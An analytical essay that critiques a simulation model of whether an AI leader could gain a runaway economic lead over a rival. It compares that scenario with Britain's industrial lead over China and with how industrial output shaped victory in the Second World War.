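The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, with four gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and production methods. The deployment gap, z, is its advantage in AI labour in use per person. The hardware gap, h, covers the chips, data centres and energy that run the AI, and the capital gap, k, covers all other machines and buildings per person.

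Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means that they are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, 1.6 five times and 4.6 a hundred times. Logarithms let Sytsma add the gaps together to get the gap in output per person, y:

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

The weights are the usual shares of capital and labour. Three more equations give the speed at which the other gaps change, per year:

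dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The term with τ applies only when z is larger than h, meaning the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. In that case, h also replaces z in the first equation and in the output formula, because AI that can't be run produces no output and its developers learn nothing from it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | Basis for the range |
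|---|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | Assumption |
| λx | How fast the technology gap shrinks or grows by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research results; forecasts of automated AI research |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip plants and data centres |
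| β | How much the leader's technology improves through wider use | 0 to 1 | Assumption |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 | Assumption |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | Assumption |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Cloud spending today; wartime spending |

A negative λ stands for everything that helps the follower catch up, such as copying, licensing and its own investment. When λ is −0.14, a gap halves in about five years if nothing else acts on it. A positive λx means a lead in technology compounds, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

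The capital gap has two versions. With fast capital, investors immediately give the leader all the extra machines that its higher productivity justifies, and y becomes x + z. With slow capital, the capital gap moves towards the income gap by only 7 to 12 percent of the difference each year, the rate at which old equipment wears out. Real economies lie between the two.

### Three routes to a runaway lead

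The simplest way for a lead to widen is through self-reinforcing AI progress, where λx is above 0. If λx is 0.1, the technology gap doubles about every seven years without help from the rest of the economy. If it is 0.5, the gap doubles in under a year and a half. The gap is measured as a logarithm, so a leader whose technology starts out twice as good as its rival's is four times as good after one doubling and 16 times as good after two.

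A lead can also grow when λx is negative. Suppose the head starts are over and hardware is plentiful. The technology gap shrinks by itself, but the leader uses its AI more widely and learns from that use. Better technology in turn makes further deployment worthwhile. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, and it produces a runaway lead if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop and the right side is the strength of catch-up. In his example, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. The left side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the loop is much stronger than catch-up.

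In the equations, if the gaps x and z both start at 0.1, each loses 0.02 a year through catching up and gains 0.09 a year from the other. Both therefore grow at 70 percent a year and double about once a year. Under fast capital, the leader's income per person rises from 1.2 times the follower's to a hundred times the follower's in four and a half years.

That speed depends on unlimited hardware. Once hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy more AI only by building more data centres, and the loop runs through its income instead. Higher income pays for hardware, the hardware runs more AI, and wider use improves the technology, which raises income again. With fast capital, this produces a runaway lead if

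βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In the same example, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is −0.2 × −0.1 = 0.02, so the lead still grows, but far more slowly because the leader spends only part of its extra income on hardware. From the same small start, with a hardware gap of 0.1, the income gap now takes about 18.5 years to become hundredfold.

Scarce hardware can also stop a runaway lead altogether. Sytsma describes a "stable gap" scenario with moderate values and a "scaling wall" scenario in which AI progress stalls. The two conditions give these results:

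| Scenario | Deployment loop: βρ against λxλz | Hardware loop: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | The lead closes either way |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | The lead widens with plentiful hardware and closes slowly when hardware is scarce |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | The lead widens either way |

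In the middle row, a chip shortage keeps the follower competitive. The follower would be worse off if both sides could buy as many chips as they wanted.

Slow capital accumulation doesn't help the follower in the same way, because it delays the effect of a technology lead on income while the lead keeps growing.

### Four thousand simulated rivalries

The real values of these parameters are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain parameter at random from its range. Each combination of head start and capital speed had 500 runs, and each run covered 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. At the top of the range, a two-year head start makes the leader about seven times as good in each respect.

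Sytsma counts a run as extreme if the leader's income per person reaches a hundred times the follower's. From an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower, a gap slightly smaller than the usual threshold for explosive growth. With strong reinvestment, the leader would then spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware every year. But China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if American income per person were a hundred times China's, total American output would be about 25 times China's.

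| Head start | Capital | Lead closes | Lead widens, but less than a hundredfold | Hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
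| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

An early lead in this model matters a great deal if the loops are strong enough, but otherwise it fades. A longer head start hardly changes how often the lead closes, which stays near 20 percent, but it makes a widening lead reach a hundredfold sooner.

A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs. λx was positive in 1,942 of them, another 80 reached the gap through reinvestment in hardware, and only two did so through the deployment loop alone. This last route is rare because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware, and the outcome then depends on how much it reinvests. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

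The middle column of the table, which holds about 28 percent of all runs, needs some caution. In these runs the leader's income after 20 years averages only 1.3 times the follower's, which few governments would call decisive. Sytsma counts them as diverging because the gap keeps growing under its equations. It might, but for a 1.3-fold gap to reach a hundredfold, its logarithm would have to double about four times, and the parameters would have to stay the same throughout.

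### What a follower can still do

Sytsma then let the follower respond in the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap. The response began when the leader's income reached five times the follower's and continued to the end of the 20 years.

One policy, "full-stack denial", is meant to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure construction. Its strong version cuts learning from deployment and reinvestment in hardware by 30 percent each, makes hardware shortages 60 percent more restrictive, and lowers λx by 0.06 and λh by 0.03. The other policy, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, procurement rules and lists of trusted suppliers to keep the leader's AI out of allied and third countries.

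| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap averted, with an intelligence explosion | Averted, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

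"Averted" means only that the gap stayed below a hundredfold until year 20. Where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. The last column is based on only about 80 runs.

Starting earlier helps most against an intelligence explosion. Strong denial then averts about a quarter of the cases, and this share falls quickly as the follower waits for a larger gap. Without an explosion, strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points, and at the fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. Sytsma's conclusion that weak action early is better than strong action late, whatever the route, therefore seems too general. A follower that faced only the hardware loop could wait a little and collect evidence, as long as it was ready to act forcefully.

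The poor results against an intelligence explosion also depend on how much Sytsma assumes policy can do. The positive values of λx run from 0 to 0.50. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which makes it negative in only 12 percent of that range, and averts 11.5 percent of the cases. Medium and weak denial lower it by 0.04 and 0.02, which makes it negative in 8 and 4 percent of the range, and avert 6.2 and 3.0 percent of the cases. These percentages are close partly by coincidence, since the other changes matter too and runs with a very low λx often don't reach a hundredfold gap even without denial. But a follower that could slow the leader's AI research enough to lower λx by much more than 0.06 would presumably do better.

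It is also hard to picture the follower restricting the leader's supplies. The best-known controls of this kind are American restrictions on chips for China, which is the follower in AI models. A follower would need control over some other supply that the leader depends on.

### How much depends on λx

The range of λx largely determines the headline results. Within Sytsma's parameter ranges, a positive λx makes the lead widen whatever the other parameters are. He draws λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the runs are bound to diverge. A little over half of the remaining runs converge.

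The extreme outcomes are even more lopsided. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 78 percent of these reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, which is about 5 percent. Readers who think self-reinforcing progress is less likely than Sytsma's draws imply can use these two rates to adjust his result:

| Chance that λx is positive | Approximate chance of a hundredfold gap within 20 years |
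|---|---|
| 62.5% (the simulations) | 51% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 0% | 5% |

Decisive dynamics usually require an intelligence explosion that outpaces copying. Many economists would call that an exceptional assumption, though the model's summary claims that none is needed.

Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.50 on forecasts of automated AI research. AI software has recently improved about as much as if computing power had doubled every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. If automated research makes this four times faster, the rate rises by 3 × 1.4. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the resulting lead remains after copying. The product is 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53.

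This calculation assumes that only the leader automates AI research. A follower whose models are four to eight months behind could probably automate its own research soon after, and much of the difference would disappear. The calculation also doesn't match the equation. It adds a fixed amount to the gap each year, while the equation multiplies λx by the gap. The two agree only when x is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. The equation understates the effect of automated research when the gap is smaller than that and exaggerates it when the gap is larger.

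The lower limit of −0.30 may understate how fast followers catch up. Sytsma bases it on studies of how quickly research results lose their value, commonly assumed to be about 15 percent a year, and doubles that rate to allow for faster catching up. At the doubled rate, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that closes 10.6 percent of the gap every month by learning from the leader. At that rate, the gap would halve in six and a half months, and λx would be about −1.3 before counting any self-reinforcement.

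Gan chose this rate, rather than measuring it, to match a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. His measure of capability also differs from Sytsma's technology gap. It is still useful to apply his rate to the flywheel example. With plentiful hardware, the lead still widens, because 0.81 is greater than 0.26. With scarce hardware, the lead now closes, because 0.09 is less than 0.13. Fast copying could therefore close a lead despite a very strong deployment loop if the leader had trouble building data centres.

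Part of the difficulty is that λx combines how much each side's AI speeds up its own research with how much each side learns from the other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two in a model of several AI developers. In the model, when laboratories improve themselves quickly but share little, small differences between them accumulate and they gradually diverge. A government could influence how much laboratories share even without knowing how strong their self-improvement is.

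### Can anyone tell which way the gap is moving?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. NDTV reports a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. But CFR suggests that the American lead may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models, which is what a positive λx would mean. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

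Even a steady gap would not show whether λx is positive or negative. Suppose λx = −0.3 and the leader has a research advantage of φ = 0.1. The gap settles at 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, which makes the leader's technology about 40 percent better for as long as the advantage lasts. An outside observer would see a rival that never catches up, although the catch-up forces are strong. A better test would be whether the gap shrinks quickly when the leader slows down, as it should if λx is negative and as it does in Gan's model.

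A growing gap can also go unnoticed when the lag in months stays steady, as with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars. Sytsma therefore advises governments to monitor the strength of the loops, for instance by tracking how fast companies deploy AI and how much of the income they spend on hardware.

### Checks and omissions

Sytsma chose wide ranges because he thought narrow ones would give a false impression of precision and might leave out important cases. He presents the results as a map of what could happen, not a forecast. When he changed the key parameters of his example scenarios by 20 percent, the type of outcome stayed the same in at least 80 of 81 reruns. Lowering the threshold for extreme cases from a hundredfold to fiftyfold increased their share by about one percentage point. Using a capital share of 0.1 instead of 0.3 changed the share of diverging runs by less than a percentage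 point, and a much wider range of depreciation rates made no real difference.

These checks support his claim that a runaway lead is possible under many assumptions. They provide little evidence about how likely it is, because none of them changes the range of λx.

The equations also let gaps grow without limit. Sytsma notes that followers might catch up faster when they are further behind, because they have more to copy. If so, many of the gaps that grow without limit would instead be very large but finite. Followers might then have a permanent but poor place in the world economy.

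A more important assumption is that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma makes it because common definitions of AGI imply it and because it lets him examine what happens once the number of workers no longer limits output. In an appendix, he allows for imperfect substitution and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible. He explains that deployment matters less while people still do much of the work, but regains its full effect as AI takes over that work.

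This result holds only if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above 1. Below 1, the same formula gives the opposite result, and Sytsma's appendix doesn't cover that case. If the economists who stress weak links are right, a leader could have a thousand times as many AI workers as its rival but only a modestly higher income.

The model leaves out third countries, alliances, trade in goods and war. A follower that expected to fall a hundredfold behind might consider using force. The model also assumes that the AI does what its owners want. Alliances and trade could change the result most, because a follower that joined a large trading bloc might have more income to spend on hardware than the leader. The hardware loop would then favour the follower.

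The leader also gets every head start in the simulations, because φ, ξ and ψ are never negative. In the real rivalry, China is ahead of the United States on some measures. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that in 2024 China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation and the United States had 393,700. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In the flywheel example with plentiful hardware, the sum of x and z grows while the difference between them shrinks. An American lead of 0.1 in technology and a Chinese lead of 0.2 in deployment would therefore end with China ahead in both. Sytsma similarly concludes that US export controls on frontier AI may not be enough if the contest depends on deployment and investment.

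## What Britain's industrial lead did and did not bring

No country has had the kind of runaway lead that Sytsma simulates. The nearest case, and the one writers on AI cite most often, is Britain in the Industrial Revolution. Britain industrialised first, became the richest large economy in the world, and in 1842 forced China, a far bigger country, to accept its terms. By 1913 the United States had surpassed Britain's total output and Germany had matched it.

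Historians call the gap that opened between Europe and Asia the Great Divergence, a term Kenneth Pomeranz coined in 2000. Pomeranz argued that the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, was as developed as Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800. Older accounts had put Europe ahead by 1500 or even 1300. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, date the break to about 1700, and Pomeranz has since accepted an eighteenth-century date. They estimate that British income per person kept rising after 1700, while income in the delta began a long decline because population grew faster than farmland. So the gap widened partly because the delta was getting poorer, for reasons that had little to do with Britain.

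### Coal, wages and knowledge

The main explanations of the divergence have different implications for how long a lead can last. Pomeranz stresses coal and colonies. Britain had coal close to its workshops and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, where enslaved people did much of the work. He estimated that replacing American cotton with British wool in 1830 would have taken more than 23 million acres of pasture. But Germany and the United States also had large coalfields, and the United States grew the cotton that Britain had to import.

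Robert Allen emphasises that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that burned coal and saved labour. He calculated that buying a spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, earned about 38 percent a year in Britain and 2.5 percent in France, and lost money in India. British engineers then kept improving their machines until they were worth buying in low-wage countries too, so on his account the leader's progress eventually helps its followers.

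*The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about AI. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Malawi who costs $2,000. If machines must be ten times cheaper to compete with workers in the poorer country, and their cost halves every three years, that country adopts them about ten years after the richer one. The delay would be much shorter for China, which has higher wages than Malawi and already uses more factory robots than any other country.

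Joel Mokyr gives more weight to what he calls useful knowledge. European scientists published and exchanged their findings, and Britain had many craftsmen who could turn ideas into working machines. Broadberry and Zhai find some support for an explanation based on innovation, since Britain's efficiency in using labour and capital rose continuously from the mid-seventeenth century while the Yangzi Delta's mostly fell. Their measure also captures new trade routes, banks and the move out of farming, so it does not isolate science. Even if science did drive the growth, findings that scientists publish and send to each other are hard for one country to keep to itself.

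Colonies come closest to an advantage that latecomers could not reproduce, because land was limited and a strong navy could keep others away from it. This resembles Davidson's argument about sunlight more than his argument about growth.

### A modest share of the world

Britain took the lead with growth that was slow by today's standards. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, reports that output grew by about 0.5 percent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 1.2 percent in the second half and 2.1 percent in the first half of the nineteenth. More than 60 percent of this growth came from a rising population. Even after 1800, output per person grew by only 0.7 percent a year, slightly less than it had after the Black Death, but Britain no longer lost its gains in long periods of decline.

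The next table gives percentages of world output, calculated from Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*.

| | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| China | 25.0 | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.2 | 8.9 |
| India | 24.5 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Germany | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 8.8 |

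The early columns are rough. Maddison wrote in *The World Economy* (2003) that the evidence before 1820 is fullest for population, and Broadberry describes many of Maddison's early income figures as "guesstimates". If the true British share in 1500 was a quarter higher or lower than Maddison's estimate, it grew between sixfold and elevenfold by 1870.

Britain's share of world manufacturing grew much more. The economic historian Paul Bairoch published these percentages in 1982, and his early figures for Asia are also uncertain.

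| | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India | 24.5 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |

Britain passed China as the largest manufacturer around 1860 and lost first place to the United States around the 1890s, so it held that position for only about 30 years.

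The gap in living standards was wider and lasted longer. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta estimate in *India and the great divergence* that Indian income per person fell from over 60 percent of the British level in 1600 to less than 15 percent in 1871. Indian incomes were already falling in the seventeenth century, long before British rule. In the 1820s, income per person in the Yangzi Delta was about half the Dutch level. The delta was about 75 percent richer than China as a whole, so the average Chinese income was less than 30 percent of the Dutch level.

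### Checking the eightfold rise

Davidson, writing for Forethought, estimates that the United States could reach about 70 percent of world output. He assumes that AI would multiply the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, a figure he takes from Britain's Industrial Revolution.

Maddison's figures show an eightfold rise, but between 1500 and 1870. A large part of it came before 1700, when Britain had almost no factories or steam engines. The result depends heavily on the starting date. The table shows this by applying the rise in Britain's ratio to the United States, which has 25 percent of world output today, and to China, which has 20 percent.

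| Period | Rise in British output relative to the rest of the world | American share after the same rise | Chinese share after the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1870 | 8.7 times | 74% | 68% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 3.4 times | 53% | 46% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1.8 times | 38% | 31% |

The period from 1700 fits the Industrial Revolution much better, though even that is generous. A gain like Britain's over that period would bring the United States barely past the half of world output that Davidson's argument requires, and would leave China short of it.

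Britain's rise was also very slow. Between 1700 and 1870, its economy outgrew the rest of the world's by about 0.7 percentage points a year. If other countries grew at 3 percent a year, the United States would have to grow at about 27 percent a year for a decade to increase its output eightfold relative to theirs. Nothing in Britain's history resembles such growth, so the case for it has to rest on what AI can do.

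### Steamers on the Yangzi

Britain's industrial lead first gave it a clear military advantage over China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842. That was about 70 years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769.

Most British warships in the First Opium War were still wooden sailing ships, but the fleet now included a few steamers, the most important of which was the *Nemesis*, an iron ship ordered by the East India Company. It could move against wind and current, and it floated high enough to enter shallow channels where the Chinese expected no warship. In January 1841 it helped destroy a squadron of war junks near the mouth of the Pearl River. The next year, steamers towed the big sailing ships up the Yangzi to Zhenjiang, where the fleet could block the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government then accepted the Treaty of Nanking, under which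 it gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

China's economy was more than six times as large as Britain's in 1820 and still almost twice as large in 1870. Britain therefore defeated China with a smaller economy. This supports Aschenbrenner's version of the growth-dominance view, in which better weapons matter more than economic size. Biddle's caution about the Gulf War also applies, because the Chinese defenders had serious weaknesses. Many guns in the river forts, for example, sat on fixed mounts and could not follow a moving ship.

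Victory in the First Opium War brought Britain trade and territory but left the Chinese government in place, and Britain fought a second war from 1856 to 1860 to win further concessions. Britain controlled India much more completely, but the East India Company had begun its conquests there with an army of mostly Indian soldiers in the 1750s, before British industry could have made much difference.

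Force can also change who benefits from trade. A commenter on the Forethought essay cited European trade after 1500 against Davidson's suggestion that German manufacturers might keep most of the gains from American AI. European traders also competed with one another and depended on overseas workers and raw materials, but their suppliers did not get most of the profits. Davidson accepted elsewhere in the discussion that military pressure can help a leader capture the gains from trade, as it did under colonialism.

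### The machines left anyway

Parliament had tried to keep British technology in Britain. An act of 1718 punished people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and from 1774 Parliament banned the export of textile machinery. These laws did not stop skilled workers from taking their knowledge abroad. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for America without revealing his trade. By the end of 1790 he had built water-powered spinning machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory, 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the design. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was making wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800.

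British businesses disagreed about the bans. Machine makers wanted foreign customers, while many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the last controls on machinery in 1843. Davidson expects the same conflict between AI companies that want to sell abroad and a government that wants to preserve its lead.

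Britain benefited from openness. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2016) credits free trade, which Parliament adopted in 1846, with helping Britain reach the second-highest output per person in the world by 1870, after Australia. But Germany and the United States then grew faster. Between 1870 and 1913, by Maddison's figures, output grew by 1.9 percent a year in Britain, 2.8 percent in Germany and 3.9 percent in the United States. American output was about equal to Britain's in 1870 and 2.3 times as large in 1913. Under Davidson's formula, two isolated economies of equal size would have stayed equal.

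According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, the United States and Germany overtook Britain largely by moving workers out of farming and improving their services, while relative productivity in manufacturing changed little. This complicates Ding's account, which traces America's rise to the spread of machine tools. That spread may explain why American factories were so productive, but it explains less about why the American economy as a whole overtook Britain's when it did.

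### A second Great Divergence?

The White House adopted the comparison in January 2026, in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The Council begins with how industrialising nations pulled away from the rest of the world and asks whether AI will cause another such divergence, but does not answer the question. It describes the past 25 years as a period of convergence, in which many poorer countries grew faster than rich ones, and then compares countries' current investment in AI, the performance of their models and how much they use them.

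The United States leads on most of these measures. In May 2025 it had about 74 percent of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, though that estimate comes from a dataset covering only 10 to 20 percent of the global total. AI use was much more evenly spread. Americans accounted for 19 percent of traffic to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because they lack electricity.

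The Council leaves AGI "generally outside the scope" of its analysis, although it accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth. Its analysis therefore omits the case in which a second divergence would be largest. The Council also does not discuss how Britain lost its lead, which matters for the policy it supports. It wants the United States to achieve "global dominance through technology exports". Exports can keep foreign customers dependent on American chips and cloud services, but those customers can also learn from them how to make their own, as buyers of British machines did.

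### What carries over to AI

Britain pulled far ahead of countries that did not industrialise, but others caught up by industrialising themselves. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* puts income per person in Mali at about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and about a twenty-fifth today. In the post's main scenario for AI, growth in the leading economies rises towards 18 percent a year, while poorer countries adopt the technology ten years late. After 25 years, incomes in those poorer countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought even this might be too optimistic, because many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies and AI may take over the low-wage factory work that helped some countries catch up.

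This part of the precedent probably carries over, and it suggests that an AI leader could dominate much of the world without dominating its nearest rival. China in 2026 has factories and engineers, and its AI models are only months behind the best, so it is much more like Germany in 1870 than like the China that the *Nemesis* attacked.

AI-driven growth is less likely to resemble Britain's in its pace and its supply of labour. Britain could not manufacture workers, and the United States overtook it partly because it had far more land and attracted millions of immigrants. If AI can replace labour, growth will depend less on population and more on chips, electricity and robots.

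Slater had to rebuild his machines by hand, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights has an exact copy at once. But running the model takes advanced chips, and only ASML can supply the machines needed to make those chips. No part of a cotton mill was as hard to replace, so export controls on chips may work better than the British bans did.

Britain's decline is also weak evidence of how long a determined government could keep a lead, because Parliament's controls were weak and it abandoned them while Britain was still ahead. A government that followed Davidson's strategy would have to maintain its controls for as long as the leading companies wanted to sell abroad.

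## Industrial output and victory in war

The side with the larger economy has usually won wars between industrial powers, although Britain defeated preindustrial China in 1842 with the smaller economy. The historian Paul Kennedy argues in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that countries grow at different speeds, that military power follows production after a delay, and that a great war then confirms the new ranking. The New York Review of Books quotes his conclusion that in the major wars between great powers "victory has always gone to the side with the greatest material resources". If he is right, a country whose AI and robots multiplied its output could expect to win any long war.

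Kennedy thought a state had to organise its resources as well as possess them. The Habsburgs ruled a vast empire in the sixteenth century but could not organise it to pay for their wars, while Sweden, with far fewer resources, fought for a time as a great power because it had an efficient government. His reviewer adds that his tables leave out nationalism and religious faith, which nobody can measure.

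### The Second World War in numbers

The Second World War is the best test of the argument. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the output of the great powers year by year.

| Year | Allied output for each unit of Axis output | Soviet output for each unit of German output |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
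| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The Allied figures include the United States and the Soviet Union throughout, though neither was fighting Germany before 1941. The early figures therefore show the resources the Allies could eventually draw on. In late 1940 Britain was the only great power still fighting Germany and Italy, whose combined economies were much larger than Britain's.

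The Allied advantage in weapons was mostly greater than the advantage in output. The next table gives production from 1942 to 1944.

| | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Combat aircraft | Major naval vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 86,000 | 153,100 | 6,755 |
| Soviet Union | 77,500 | 84,800 | 55 |
| Britain | 20,700 | 61,600 | 651 |
| Germany | 35,200 | 65,000 | 703 (submarines) |
| Japan | 2,400 | 40,700 | 438 |
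| Italy | 2,000 | 8,900 | 218 |
| Allies to Axis | 4.7 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |

Harrison attributes part of this to the Allies' use of mass production. Their factories turned out a few standard designs in enormous numbers, while German industry relied on skilled craftsmen who kept improving the product. Germany began to switch to mass production only in 1942 and 1943.

The war between Germany and the Soviet Union fits Kennedy's argument poorly, because the country with the smaller economy won. In 1942 the Soviet economy was only about two thirds the size of Germany's, and both countries spent a little over 60 percent of their output on the war. Yet the Soviet Union made 24,400 tanks that year to Germany's 6,200, and almost twice as many combat aircraft. The Soviet Union also received supplies from its allies, and Germany was building submarines as well, but most of the German army was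 fighting in the east.

Total output can also exaggerate a country's strength if its people are poor. China's economy was larger than Japan's in 1938, even counting Japan's colonies, but it collapsed after Japan attacked. Harrison (2004) explains in *Why the Rich Won* that a poor country needs most of its adults to grow food, so it can spare few for the army or the arms factories. He finds that prewar income per head explains about three fifths of the differences in how well 20 economies held up across both world wars. The Soviet Union was the main exception, because its planners could take food and labour by force.

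### How America mobilised

Economic size helps in war only after a country has turned it into weapons, and in 1940 the United States had hardly begun. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* describes soldiers on manoeuvres that year carrying broomsticks for rifles. When President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, critics ridiculed him, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*. The country made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them military, and more than 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history.

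The quickest step was to convert existing plants. Army trucks could be built on civilian production lines, and carmakers stopped making cars for the public. But no civilian factory made bombers or tanks in large numbers, so the United States also had to build new plants. The government paid for more than 90 percent of industrial construction in 1942. The table uses Gropman's figures for construction and Harrison's for the rest. Harrison counts American weapons only from December 1941.

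| | New industrial construction | Military share of national income | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $0.6 billion | 2% | – | – |
| 1941 | $2.0 billion | 11% | 900 (December) | 1,400 (December) |
| 1942 | $3.8 billion | 31% | 27,000 | 24,900 |
| 1943 | $2.2 billion | 42% | 38,500 | 54,100 |
| 1944 | $1.0 billion | 42% | 20,500 | 74,100 |

Construction peaked a year before tank production and two years before aircraft production. The 27,000 tanks produced in 1942 were also far short of Roosevelt's target for that year, which was 45,000 according to the government pamphlet *Conversion*.

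The new plants needed people who knew how to run them. Manufacturing employment rose from 10.2 million in 1939 to 16.6 million in 1944, and many of the new workers had never worked in a factory. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 the war industries were still about 75 percent as efficient as similar peacetime industries had been in 1939. They improved with practice, and the time needed to build a Liberty ship, the standard wartime freighter, fell from 105 days in July 1942 to about 50 a year later and 40 by the end of the war.

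Materials ran short too. Japan's conquests cut American imports of natural rubber from 265,000 tons in the last quarter of 1941 to 11,000 in the third quarter of 1942. The US government created a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, but its output did not match the lost imports until 1944. Copper was so scarce in 1942 that the Army released 2,800 soldiers to work as miners.

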